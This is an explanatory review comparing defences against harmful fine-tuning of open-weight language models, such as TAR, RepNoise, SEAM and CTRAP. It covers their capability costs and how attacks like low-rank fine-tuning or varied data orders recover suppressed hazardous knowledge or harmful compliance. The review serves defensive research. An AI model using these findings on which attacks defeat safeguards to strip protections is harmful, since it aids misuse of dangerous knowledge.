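The scores aren't enough to determine which version Tamirisa and colleagues ran. With λ_TR at 1, the finished model had 62.5% retained accuracy, so the second phase had recovered 2.8 of the 7.6 points lost to Random Mapping. Anchoring to the original model would encourage this recovery. But the retain loss also includes ordinary prediction loss, which could repair some of the damage whichever model was used as the reference.

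### How far the resistance reached

An attacker needs only one attack to work, and an average can hide a successful one. The 35.2% average in biosecurity could mean that every attack reached about 35%, or that 22 attacks reached 30% and four reached 64%. Tamirisa and colleagues describe most results as close to guessing, but they report that TAR did not withstand fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. The attacks simulated in training all updated the full set of weights.

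The researchers expected that future work could easily fix this weakness, because they had already fixed a similar one. One type of attack had defeated earlier versions of TAR, so they added a short simulation of it to the training. Hazardous accuracy after that attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. A developer can therefore patch a known weakness before release. But the resistance depended heavily on which attacks the developer had thought of, and attackers can choose theirs after the weights are public.

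TAR generalised to attacks longer than the simulated ones it was trained on. In one test of 1,000 steps, more than 15 times the length of the simulated attacks, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, which is the loss from guessing uniformly among about 1,100 tokens. With LLMU, an unlearning method that doesn't simulate attacks, the loss dropped in under 20 steps to the range where unlearned knowledge often returns. Lengthening TAR's simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64 kept the loss high for longer.

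Qi and colleagues later found that the results at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the attacker's data. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced their earlier, steadier results to a bug. The data loader had ignored the random seeds they chose, so the test attacks reused data orders from the model's training. After fixing the bug, they repeated a 1,000-step attack five times. The loss stayed high for the first 500 steps in every run, and then the runs diverged.

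The published scores reflect this correction and the cleaned retain set. For the first biosecurity model, Tamirisa and colleagues had reported an average hazardous accuracy of 31.3% after 28 attacks, most of them 1,000 steps long. The corrected average is higher, 35.2%, even though the attacks are half as long.

### The refusal version

Maximum entropy is a poor target for a refusal safeguard because a model that guesses at random can't explain a refusal. Tamirisa and colleagues instead used the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss for refusal. This loss compares a refusal with a harmful reply to the same request, and is low when the model favours the refusal more strongly than the original model does. The simulated attacks train the copy on harmful replies, and the outer loop adjusts the weights so that the copy still favours refusal.

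This version used 100 outer steps, with λ_TR at 0.1 and λ_retain at 1. Tamirisa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions for another 100 steps to improve its general ability. They measured attack success, in per cent, before tampering and after five fine-tuning attacks, using HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests and adversarial prompts.

| Model | MT-Bench | Attack success at release | Average attack success after tampering |
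|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.1 | 14.7 | 72.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 8.0 | 1.4 | 84.8 |
| TAR | 6.3 | 31.4 | 63.9 |

Circuit breakers protected the model best at release but worst after tampering, when it complied with harmful requests more often than the original model did. A safeguard's resistance to hostile prompts is evidently a poor predictor of its resistance to fine-tuning.

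TAR's results here are much weaker than for hazardous knowledge. It lowered attack success after tampering by 8.6 percentage points compared with no added safeguard, and about two thirds of attempts still succeeded. Before tampering, the TAR model was more than twice as likely as the original to comply with harmful requests. Tamirisa and colleagues say that reducing attack success at this stage was not their priority, and suggest combining TAR with circuit breakers, which might reduce it both before and after tampering.

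Tamirisa and colleagues also conclude that TAR largely preserves benign capabilities, because Llama's MT-Bench score after TAR, 6.3, is higher than the scores of some fairly capable open-weight models. This is a weak test, since a user choosing between versions of Llama would care about the drop from 8.1 to 6.3. Neither RMU nor circuit breakers lowered MT-Bench scores by more than a quarter of a point in their inventors' own tests. Tamirisa and colleagues leave TAR's full effect on capabilities to future work.

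In their work on hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues call the loss of retained accuracy a modest trade-off and compare it to the accuracy that image classifiers lose when trained to withstand manipulated images. In an October 2024 talk, Mantas Mazeika, one of the project's leaders, acknowledged "a degradation in benign performance on MMLU" and stressed that the method resisted tampering better than others.

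### Harmless fine-tuning and the stated limits

Tamirisa and colleagues tested whether TAR models could still be fine-tuned by training two of them on economics texts. Accuracy on the economics questions in MMLU rose from 59.7% to 64.7% for the biosecurity model and from 58.6% to 62.8% for the chemical one. Accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions rose by 2.0 points for the biosecurity model and fell by 0.9 for the chemical one. The models could therefore still learn a harmless subject without losing their safeguards. The conditions were favourable, however, because economics is far from both hazards and the learning rate was a tenth of the lower of the two rates used in the simulated biosecurity attacks.

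Tamirisa and colleagues studied only attacks by supervised fine-tuning. They describe tamper resistance as something that makes attacks harder at first, but that people will eventually get around.

They also found that when TAR kept hazardous accuracy low after an attack, retained accuracy was low as well. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's job. But they warn that a legitimate user whose training data include text like the forget set may also end up with a poor model. This could happen to a hospital that fine-tunes the biosecurity model on its own medical literature, because the forget set is drawn partly from cell biology.

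## How much capability tamper-resistant models lose in independent tests

Tamirisa and colleagues used one benchmark, MMLU, to measure how much general capability a model lost with TAR's biosecurity safeguard, and found a drop of 12.6 points. In December 2024, Qi and colleagues ran seven general benchmarks on the two biosecurity models that Tamirisa's team had released. They found a similar loss on MMLU, but both models had lost most of their ability in mathematics and programming.

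### Seven benchmarks, two TAR models

MATH contains competition problems, which are harder than the school problems in GSM8K. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python programs, and BBH is a set of reasoning tasks that were difficult for earlier language models. TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. All scores except MT-Bench are percentages.

| Benchmark | Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
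|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
| MT-Bench | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| BBH | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| MATH | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| GSM8K | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |

Qi and colleagues ran each test five times, and the 95% confidence intervals extend at most 2.6 points either side of the average, so random variation between runs can't explain the losses. They read the models' answers and found that many were nonsense. They note that another group had seen the same collapse in TAR models.

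Tamirisa and colleagues removed biology examples from the second model's retain set, and that model scored much higher than the first on BBH and HumanEval. There is no obvious reason why removing biology text would improve a model's programming, so other differences between the two training runs, or random variation between runs, may also have contributed.

Conversational ability declined less than mathematical ability, with MT-Bench scores falling 1.2 to 1.5 points. This may be because the retain set included instruction-following examples.

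Even without tampering, the TAR models also complied with more harmful requests than the original model. On SORRY-Bench, a broad set of such requests, the original model complied with 22.2%, the first TAR model with 58.3% and the second with 32.2%. On HEx-PHI, a similar set, the rates were 4.3%, 29.9% and 18.8%. Qi and colleagues suggest that TAR undid some of the model's original refusal training. A retain set with more refusals, like the one Zou and colleagues used for circuit breakers, might have prevented this.

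### Why the collapse barely shows on MMLU

The usual scoring programs for MMLU and WMDP pick whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability as the next token, however low that probability is, so the model doesn't need to write an answer.

Suppose the right answer is B, and a damaged model gives B a probability of 0.4% and each of the other letters 0.2%, with the remaining 99% spread over fragments of code and foreign words. The program marks the question correct because B is more probable than A, C or D. A user who typed in the same question would almost always get a fragment of code or a foreign word.

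Mathematics and programming tests require written answers, in which a small chance of error at each token adds up. If each token in a 100-token solution had an independent 99.9% chance of being acceptable, the whole solution would be acceptable about 90% of the time. With a 98% chance per token, this falls to 13%. Real errors depend on one another, because the model predicts each token from the text so far, and a bad token makes further errors more likely.

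Letter probabilities therefore hid both the hazardous biology knowledge the first TAR model had kept and the general ability it had lost.

### Correcting for guesses

Part of the contrast between MMLU and GSM8K comes from guessing, which earns about 25% on MMLU and almost nothing on GSM8K. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance c of guessing right. Its expected score is

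s = k + (1 − k)c,

which gives

k = (s − c)/(1 − c).

Correcting for chance accuracy (c = 0.25) lowers the original model's MMLU score from 65.7% to 54.3% and the second TAR model's from 55.0% to 40.0%. By this measure, the second TAR model lost 26% of the original's knowledge, compared with a 16% relative drop in raw score. The first TAR model lost 25% by the same measure.

GSM8K scores need no correction for guessing. On that test, the first TAR model lost 98% of the original score and the second lost 94%. The losses were 93% and 61% on HumanEval, and 81% and 79% on MATH. Guessing therefore explains only a small part of the difference between tests, and most of it must come from the kind of answer each test requires or the subjects it covers.

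The formula is only approximate. A model that can rule out two of four options guesses right half the time, and a model with a habit of choosing "C" doesn't guess evenly. The formula also doesn't work for scores below chance, but those scores are still informative. Many BBH questions list only a few possible answers, so guessing would score much higher than the first TAR model's 3.4%. Most of that model's replies therefore can't have contained an answer that the program could read.

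### The same question with written answers

MMLU-Pro resembles MMLU in content, but a model usually has to write out its reasoning and its choice. Hossain and colleagues used it in *TAMPERBENCH* to measure the general ability of 21 open-weight models, including five safeguarded versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For these five, they used the weights released by each defence's developers, so a poor result could not come from a mistake in reproducing the training.

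The TAR model scored about 18% on the 560-question test, compared with about 45% for the original Llama. The standard error of the TAR model's score is about 1.6 points. If guessing scores 10%, the TAR model lost 77% of the original's margin above guessing.

Some of this loss came from answer format. In an earlier version of the study, with 140 questions, the TAR model scored 16% and the original 44%. The prompt asked for the letter of an option, but 22% of the TAR model's replies gave no letter, often because the model wrote out the option's text instead. When Hossain and colleagues had another language model grade the full replies, the TAR model's score rose to 24%. Answer format therefore accounted for 8 of the 28 points lost. The other 20 points were wrong answers, and they amount to 59% of the original model's margin above guessing, more than twice the corrected loss on MMLU.

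The TAR model that Hossain and colleagues tested may not be one of the two that Qi and colleagues tested, because TAR has one version for hazardous knowledge and another for refusal. Hossain and colleagues compare their result with the published loss for biosecurity, from 67.3% to 54.7% on MMLU, which suggests they used a biosecurity model. But after tampering, their model refused far more harmful requests than the original Llama did, which is more likely with the refusal version. The safest reading is that a released TAR model lost more than half of its measured knowledge when it had to write its answers.

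When a model's MMLU-Pro score drops sharply, its scores on other tests usually drop too. Hossain and colleagues compared several capability tests before and after tampering, in 48 combinations of model and attack. When MMLU-Pro fell by at least 10% of its original value, scores on tests of conversation, instruction following, mathematics and coding each fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases. Changes on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, showed no such relation. MMLU-Pro is therefore a poor guide to how much a biosecurity safeguard harms a model's ability in biology, the subject where damage is most likely.

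### What TAR's loss bought

Hossain and colleagues tested each model against nine kinds of tampering, some malicious and some ordinary harmless fine-tuning. For most kinds, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result within their 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy. They measured harmfulness by StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1.

TAR's highest harmfulness score after tampering was 0.12 lower than the original Llama's but still above 0.74, as it was for all 21 models. TAR made more difference to the average. When a smaller model trained for the purpose scored the replies again, mean harmfulness after malicious tampering was 0.41 with TAR and 0.76 without it. So an attacker who tried one method would fail more often against TAR, but one who tried them all would still end up with a harmful model.

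Part of this benefit may come from TAR's damage to the model. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing replies, so a less capable model can look safer even if it refuses no more often. Hossain and colleagues saw this in Qwen models without special safeguards. After malicious tampering, a base model with 0.6 billion parameters had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.76, and one with 8 billion averaged 0.84. Their refusal rates were similar, at 12% and 10%, and most of the difference in scores came from answer quality.

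TAR lowered the quality of answers, but it also raised the refusal rate after malicious tampering from 10% to 38%. Models with the other four defences, including circuit breakers, refused about as rarely as the original Llama, at 9% to 13%. CRL, which extends circuit breakers by training the model to group its activations on harmful requests together, lowered mean harmfulness only from 0.76 to 0.70 in the second scoring.

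The 10% limit on lost capability also allows a smaller absolute drop for a damaged model. An attack on the original Llama counted only if the model lost no more than about 4.5 points on MMLU-Pro, or 25 of the 560 questions. For the TAR model, the limit was 1.8 points, or ten questions, which is close to the random error in the score. Some strong attacks on TAR may have been excluded by chance, which would make the defence look better than it is. However, an attacked TAR model that stayed within the limit was much less capable than a tampered copy of the original, so an attacker would gain less from it.

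Hossain and colleagues also trained a TAR model with the original code to check that their copy of the method worked. After five attacks from the original paper, the model's average harmfulness was 0.717, compared with 0.760 for the unprotected model. This modest benefit is in line with the small improvement Tamirisa and colleagues reported for refusal.

### Large losses from a defence's settings

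Developers usually choose a defence's settings for a particular model, and the same settings may do more damage to another. When Hossain and colleagues trained defences from scratch, two of them, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the MMLU-Pro scores of Llama models to between 7% and 9%, slightly below the score expected from random guessing.

CTRL rewrites training examples to make them more predictable to the model. T-Vaccine perturbs the activations of safety-relevant layers while the model learns to refuse, to make it less sensitive to the kind of shift that harmful fine-tuning causes. Neither method is meant to remove knowledge.

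Hossain and colleagues found that the CTRL-trained model did poorly on MMLU-Pro because it kept repeating the reasoning and answer from one of the solved examples at the start of the prompt instead of answering the new question. A model trained on the same kind of harmless data without CTRL's rewriting did the same, so the defence itself wasn't the cause. By CTRL's own measure of helpfulness, the CTRL-trained model was about as good as before. Hossain and colleagues had already cut the training from 50 passes over the data to 5, because 50 made the model lose most of its knowledge.

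A near-zero score of this kind is a problem for a user whose prompts contain examples, but it is weak evidence that the model has lost the knowledge. It also shows that an independent test can overstate how much capability a model must lose to gain a defence, if better training data or settings would have avoided the damage.

Booster adds a penalty to safety training for the progress that one step of harmful fine-tuning would make. With its initial settings, it lowered MMLU-Pro scores by 14 points. Hossain and colleagues then ran a 30-trial search over settings such as the learning rate, penalty size and number of training examples, which reduced the drop to 8 points. The search selected only for low harmfulness after an attack. A search that also rewarded general ability might do better, though it might not eliminate the drop.

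TAR's result is therefore more informative than CTRL's. TAR's developers chose the settings, trained the model on the hardware they wanted and released it as an example of the method, but the model still lost most of its ability to write correct answers.

### RepNoise: a small cost and a fragile defence

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) reported that a defence called RepNoise caused almost no loss of ability in Llama-2-7B-Chat, though its inventors ran the tests themselves. Scores fell from 46% to 45% on MMLU, from 58% to 57% on HellaSwag, and from 74% to 72% on ARC, a science exam. Four other tests changed by one point or less.

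RepNoise minimises a loss with three parts:

L = L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful.

Training lowers L_harmless and raises L_harmful, the ordinary prediction losses on harmless and harmful text. L_noise measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise at every layer. RMU has a single fixed target, whereas RepNoise is designed to give these activations the same distribution as noise, so that they carry no information about the text. RepNoise doesn't anchor activations on harmless text to a reference checkpoint. Ordinary training on harmless examples was apparently enough to protect the scores above.

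Rosati and colleagues think the method works because it changes layers throughout the model. When they froze the first ten layers during safety training, the defence stopped working. Changing many layers therefore doesn't have to reduce capability much, at least for a defence as weak as this one later proved to be.

Most of the capability tests were multiple-choice, so they could have missed a collapse in written answers. But Rosati and colleagues also measured how well the protected model could be fine-tuned, which papers on defences often leave out. They trained the original and the protected model on five harmless writing tasks, such as turning a table of restaurant details into a sentence. On every task, the two models' scores for word overlap with the reference texts ended within 0.01 of each other. A model that could write only nonsense would have had more trouble matching the original.

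Rosati and colleagues also reported that RepNoise strongly resisted harmful fine-tuning. They used a classifier to score the harmfulness of replies from 0 to 1. After fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples, the unprotected model scored between 0.72 and 0.74, and the RepNoise model scored 0.12 or 0.13. They warned that the defence could fail against stronger attacks or harmful questions from a collection unlike the one used in safety training.

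Qi and colleagues found that RepNoise could fail without either of these. They ran each of the original attacks five times on the released model, and in two settings the most harmful result almost matched the unprotected model's. The original figures were within the range of these results, so Rosati and colleagues had reported them correctly, but their test had no random variation and produced only one outcome per setting.

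As a control, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with random weights, and therefore no knowledge, on the same 10,000 harmful examples. Its harmfulness score was between 0.82 and 0.86, higher than the real Llama's. The model had learned to imitate how harmful text looks, and the classifier rated the imitation as harmful. In all such tests, a high harmfulness score is weak evidence that an answer would help anyone, unless the testers also measure capability.

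### Four defences on one model

The comparison so far involves different models and safeguard goals, since RepNoise protected refusal behavior in Llama 2 and TAR suppressed biology knowledge in Llama 3. LLM GAT, a research group, applied eight methods for suppressing hazardous biology knowledge to the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and released 64 of the resulting models.

In these tests the original model scored 64% on MMLU and 7.8 on MT-Bench. TAR lowered MMLU to 54%, close to its score in every earlier test, but it lowered MT-Bench to 1.2. LLM GAT describes the resulting model as struggling with basic fluency. The released TAR models still scored above 5 on MT-Bench in Qi and colleagues' tests, so the training settings must matter a good deal here too.

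GradDiff, which doesn't simulate tampering, had much the same result, scoring 52% on MMLU and 1.3 on MT-Bench. So even without tamper-resistance training, a model can stop writing sensibly while keeping about four fifths of its MMLU score.

The table below compares the inventors' results with independent ones. LLM GAT reported the independent MMLU and MT-Bench scores and the accuracy on hazardous questions after the most effective tampering attack. Without a safeguard, that accuracy was 71%.

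| Defence | Cost in the inventors' tests | Cost in independent tests | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | MMLU 58.1 → 57.1 | MMLU 64 → 59, MT-Bench 7.8 → 6.8 | Hazardous accuracy 57% after attack |
| Circuit breakers | MMLU 65.6 → 65.0 | MMLU 64 → 61, MT-Bench 7.8 → 7.6 | Hazardous accuracy 66% after attack; refusals after attack about as rare as with no defence |
| RepNoise | MMLU 46 → 45 | MMLU 64 → 59, MT-Bench 7.8 → 7.1 | Hazardous accuracy 65% after attack; refusal version failed in some repeat runs |
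| TAR | MMLU 67.3 → 54.7 | MMLU 64 → 54, MT-Bench 7.8 → 1.2; GSM8K 74.4 → 4.8 and MMLU-Pro 45 → 18 for released models | Hazardous accuracy 36% after attack; worst-case harmfulness 0.12 lower |

Independent tests found that RMU, circuit breakers and RepNoise each lost two to four points more on MMLU than their inventors had found. The inventors used different models or different safeguards, so this doesn't mean they measured badly. Only TAR lost about as much on MMLU as its inventors had reported, and its additional losses were on tests they had not run on the biosecurity model.

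TAR's 36% is by far the best result in the last column. But in repeated tests, Qi and colleagues recovered most of the knowledge that TAR had suppressed in the released model. Both results could be right, since the models and attacks were different. LLM GAT's model may also have resisted because it was so badly damaged. To use it, an attacker would have had to restore its ability to write as well as its knowledge of biology.

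RMU lost as much MMLU accuracy as RepNoise and resisted the attack somewhat better, while circuit breakers lost less and resisted it slightly less well. These are too few methods to establish a general rule, but the results are evidence against the idea that a defence's durability is proportional to the capability it loses. GradDiff lost even more MMLU accuracy than TAR, and its accuracy on hazardous questions still rose to 67% after the attack.

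### Combining safety and capability in one score

Two columns of results make it hard to rank defences, so some researchers merge them. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, fine-tune a model on hazardous or related text for 500 steps and test it every 100 steps. At each test they compute

score = safety × capability.

Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions in WMDP that the model gets wrong. Capability is its average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC. The score is the product of the two, averaged over the whole run, so a model that fails after 400 steps scores higher than one that fails after 50, even if both end in the same state. Multiplying safety by capability stops a useless model from earning a high score through safety alone, which averaging them would allow.

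TAR ranked last of the eleven models, with a score of 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the discussion. Its average safety was 0.917 and its average capability was 0.144. Circuit breakers scored 0.297, an unprotected Llama 3.1 scored 0.316, and latent adversarial training, a defence that disturbs a model's activations during safety training, scored 0.321. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence against tampering, scored highest, at 0.358.

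TAR's low capability score is a valid warning, but its high safety score is misleading. A safety score of 0.917 means the model answered only 8.3% of the hazardous questions correctly, while guessing would get 25%. The test required written answers, and many of the replies must have been unreadable, but the scoring program counted each of those as safe. The study's published example settings list the second TAR biosecurity model, which scored 55% on MMLU when Qi and colleagues tested it.

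A model that guessed every answer would have a safety of 0.75 and a capability of roughly 0.25, which multiply to a score of 0.19. It would beat TAR and come close to an unprotected Llama with 1 billion weights, which scored 0.194. Correcting both factors for guessing would solve this problem, because the guesser's safety would then be 1 and its capability 0, for a total score of 0.

The product can also hide large differences between models. A model with a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.40 scores 0.30, the same as a model with those two values swapped. The first is a mediocre assistant with no measurable knowledge of hazardous biology, while the second is a good assistant that answers 60% of the hazardous questions correctly. A developer worried about biological weapons would not consider them equal. Dahlgren and Muhamed let users weight the two factors by raising either to a power,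 but then the ranking depends on the powers they choose.

Small gaps in the ranking mean little because each test used only 100 questions. When Dahlgren and Muhamed changed the number of examples the attack processed at each step, the unprotected Llama's score fell by 0.022, from 0.314 to 0.292, which is more than the gap between that model and circuit breakers. They conclude that the ranking is stable, which is true of TAR's last place but not of the order in the middle.

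The score also rewards capability during an attack, so a model designed to become useless when attacked would lose points for doing so.

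## Models designed to lose their abilities when tampered with

Some researchers try to build models that work normally at release and lose their abilities only when someone fine-tunes them on harmful data. These defences are meant to ensure that an attacker who trains a model to comply with harmful requests also makes it unable to help with them. The released TAR models, by contrast, had accidentally lost most of their ability in mathematics before anyone tampered with them, which affected every user.

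In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) sorted fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning by their intended effect. Twelve, including TAR, RepNoise and Booster, mainly try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three, SEAM, CTRAP and SDD, all appeared in 2025 and rely on collapse, meaning that the model loses its general abilities when someone tampers with it.

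### Self-destructing models in 2023

The term "self-destructing" is older than these methods and originally meant something narrower. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, which they published at a conference in 2023, proposed training a model so that it gives an attacker no head start on one chosen task. They measured the head start, for an attacker with n training examples, as

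E(n) = (best score starting from the released weights) − (best score starting from random weights).

The defence succeeds if E(n) is zero or less, which means the attacker might as well train a new model. The released model doesn't have to lose any other ability, even after an attack. The method, MLAC, simulates fine-tuning during safety training, as TAR later did.

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, with the aim of letting it identify a person's occupation from a short professional biography but not their gender. They first replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a model with random weights learned to identify gender from ten examples. After MLAC, fine-tuning the model to identify gender worked about as well as starting from random weights, regardless of the number of examples. Simulating 16 steps of an attack during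 training was enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

The protected model could still learn to identify occupations, and it needed fewer examples than the original model. But MLAC had already trained it on that task, so this is weak evidence of how well the model can be fine-tuned in general. Henderson and colleagues left other harmless tasks to future work.

### Opposed gradients

To make harmful fine-tuning damage everything else, a developer has to link two losses. Let L_h be the model's loss on harmful examples and L_b its loss on benign ones, with gradients g_h and g_b. One step of harmful fine-tuning with step size η moves the weights from θ to θ − ηg_h. For a small step, the benign loss changes by

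L_b(θ − ηg_h) − L_b(θ) ≈ −η (g_h · g_b).

If the dot product is positive, harmful fine-tuning also improves the model on benign text, and if it is zero, benign performance stays the same. The designer of a self-destructive model wants it to be negative, so that each step of harmful fine-tuning raises the benign loss. A developer who wants to limit the side effects of unlearning tries to bring the same kind of dot product close to zero.

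Suppose g_h = (1, 0) and g_b = (−2, 1). Their dot product is −2, so a harmful step of size 0.1 raises the benign loss by 0.2. The same step lowers the harmful loss by only 0.1.

The dot product is the same in either order, so by the same approximation, a benign step of size 0.1 raises the harmful loss by 0.2. This would make harmful replies less likely, which would be useful because ordinary fine-tuning often erodes safeguards by accident.

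The approximation describes only one small step from the released weights. Both gradients change as the weights move, so they may not stay opposed for a whole attack. The damage depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as the angle between them. If g_b were (−0.02, 0.01), the angle would be the same but the benign loss would rise by only 0.002. If further benign training would hardly improve a model, its benign gradient is short, so the first harmful step does little damage.

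### How the three methods create the link

**SEAM** works on the gradients directly. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, minimise

L = L_unlearn + α L_refuse + β cos(g_h, g_b).

The last term is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which training pushes towards −1. L_unlearn falls as the model gets worse at predicting harmful replies, so an attacker needs more steps to restore those replies, and the extra steps do more damage. L_refuse is the ordinary prediction loss on refusals of the same harmful requests.

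Lowering the cosine requires knowing how the gradients change when the weights change. The exact answer involves a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, which for a model with 7 billion weights has 49 quintillion entries. SEAM needs only the product of this matrix H with a vector v, and estimates it from two ordinary gradients computed at nearby weights:

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε.

Wang and colleagues set ε to 0.001. Much larger or smaller values either damaged the released model or weakened the collapse.

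SEAM doesn't simulate an attack beyond computing the harmful gradient. It also has no loss on benign text, which affects training only through its gradient, g_b. The refusal term protects the model's performance in normal use. When Wang and colleagues removed this term, the model scored close to random guessing at release. They think learning to refuse keeps the activations on harmful prompts stable while the unlearning term pushes against them.

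**CTRAP** simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to be useless after it. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, minimise

L = L_align(θ) + λ L_collapse(θ − αg_h),

where L_collapse is the average of −ln p("error") over every position in a set of ordinary conversations. It is low when the model predicts the word "error" whatever the context. L_align trains the unattacked model to refuse harmful requests and to answer ordinary ones. The same conversations appear in both terms, so the model learns to answer them properly at θ and with "error" one harmful step away.

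By the same small-step formula, a harmful step changes the collapse loss by about −α times the dot product of g_h and the gradient of the collapse loss. CTRAP therefore makes that product positive, so that moving towards harmful replies also moves the model towards "error". The extra term makes safety training take 2.8 times as long.

**SDD** (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way, without simulating an attack or adding a new loss, on harmful requests paired with good answers to unrelated questions. A request for help with bullying, for example, might get a short biography of J.K. Rowling. A filter replaces any answer whose meaning is too close to the request. Chen and colleagues reason that an attacker has to make these fluent, informative answers less likely, and that the model will then lose its ability to write such text at all.

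This reasoning has a gap, because fine-tuning could teach the model not to answer that request with a biography while leaving it able to write biographies when asked. Chen and colleagues prove that harmful fine-tuning reduces general ability under some conditions in a simplified model, but the proof doesn't show that SDD creates those conditions in a real language model.

None of the three methods anchors activations to a reference checkpoint. They protect normal use with ordinary training on refusals, conversations or well-written answers.

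### Collapse in models without a defence

Harmful fine-tuning can cost a model most of its general capability even if the model has no defence. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful fine-tuning settings without considering capability, undefended Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%, a loss of 84% of its margin above guessing. A search that also considered capability found settings that made the same model harmful with little loss of capability.

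A low score after an attack is not enough to show that a self-destructive defence works. The defended model must also lose much more capability than an undefended model does under the same fine-tuning. This must happen under attacks that would leave an undefended model capable, because an attacker can avoid settings that ruin any model.

### SEAM's costs and its main result

Wang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B in their main experiments and measured general capability as the average score on four multiple-choice tests. SEAM lowered that average from 51.6% to 50.8% and the MMLU score from 45.8% to 45.0%.

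They also fine-tuned the original and the protected model on harmless tasks. On GSM8K, the protected model scored 17.3%, compared with 18.8% for the original. It did slightly better at classifying film reviews (94.4% against 94.0%) and slightly worse at sorting news articles by topic (89.7% against 90.0%). On AlpacaEval, which compares models' written responses to general instructions, it scored 43.7% against 40.4%. GSM8K and AlpacaEval both require written answers, so these scores show that the protected model had not suffered the kind of collapse that multiple-choice tests missed in TAR.

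Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both models at five strengths on 1,000 harmful examples. The next table shows the results. Harmfulness is a classifier's average score for the model's replies to harmful requests. All figures are percentages, and those after fine-tuning are averages of 20 runs.

| Harmful fine-tuning | Harmfulness, undefended | Capability, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Capability, SEAM |
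|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 51.6 | 5.0 | 50.8 |
| Weakest | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| Second | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| Third | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| Fourth | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| Strongest | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The undefended model became harmful and kept nearly all its ability. The SEAM model fell to about the level of guessing under the two strongest attacks, and its replies became strings of commas and words such as "the" and "to". Under the three weaker attacks, it kept at least half of its margin above guessing but still gave few harmful replies, so collapse can't be the only reason it resisted the attacks. The unlearning and refusal terms probably account for much of the rest.

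The collapse seems to come from the opposed gradients. When Wang and colleagues reduced the weight β on the cosine term from 0.01 to 0.0001, the fourth attack produced a model with 67.5% harmfulness and 47.3% capability. With β at 0.001, harmfulness was 0.0% and capability was 25.1%.

Other models lost more capability at release. SEAM lowered the average by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-3B, 2.6 on Qwen2.5-7B, 3.8 on Llama-3.2-3B and 6.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The 6.3-point drop is about a sixth of Llama-3.1-8B's margin above guessing. Some of the loss may come from ordinary refusal training, because these models were less safe to begin with. SEAM reduced Llama-3.1-8B's harmfulness before any attack from 30.7% to 6.7%.

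Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10% and its capability above 30%. No attack in the main tests on Llama-2-7B met both conditions, but one attack on each of the Llama 3 models did. Llama-3.1-8B reached 12.6% harmfulness with 35.5% capability, and Llama-3.2-3B reached 17.5% with 40.4%. Both were still much less harmful than the undefended versions, which reached about 78% harmfulness after the same fine-tuning.

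Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a collapsed model with 50 passes over 10,000 examples, but its capability rose from 24.5% to at most 25.8%. An attacker doesn't need to repair a collapsed copy, however, because the released weights are still public. They can download the model again, losing only the cost of one training run.

### CTRAP on harmful, mixed and benign data

Yi and colleagues tested CTRAP by fine-tuning protected models on harmful data, on harmless data with some harmful examples, and on harmless data alone. They tracked the loss on harmful examples and the collapse loss. On purely harmful data, the model learned to predict harmful replies while the collapse loss changed sharply. Both losses changed more slowly on the mixed data and stayed about the same on the harmless data. Yi and colleagues describe the collapse loss as rising when the model collapses, but by their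 formula it should fall, so the loss curves are better evidence of when the model collapses than of how much.

After fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, an ordinarily aligned Gemma2-9B gave harmful replies 65.5% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the model with CTRAP. The CTRAP model's rate was only 2.5% after 300 examples, so the protection weakened as the attacker used more data. In a sample reply, the CTRAP model began a sentence and then repeated "error" for the rest of the reply.

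When a quarter of the training data was harmful, the rates were 28.4% for the ordinary model and 3.3% for CTRAP. SEAM gave a similar result on Llama-2-7B. When a fifth of the data was harmful, harmfulness was 76.6% for the undefended model and 9.5% for the SEAM model, whose capability stayed at 50.8%.

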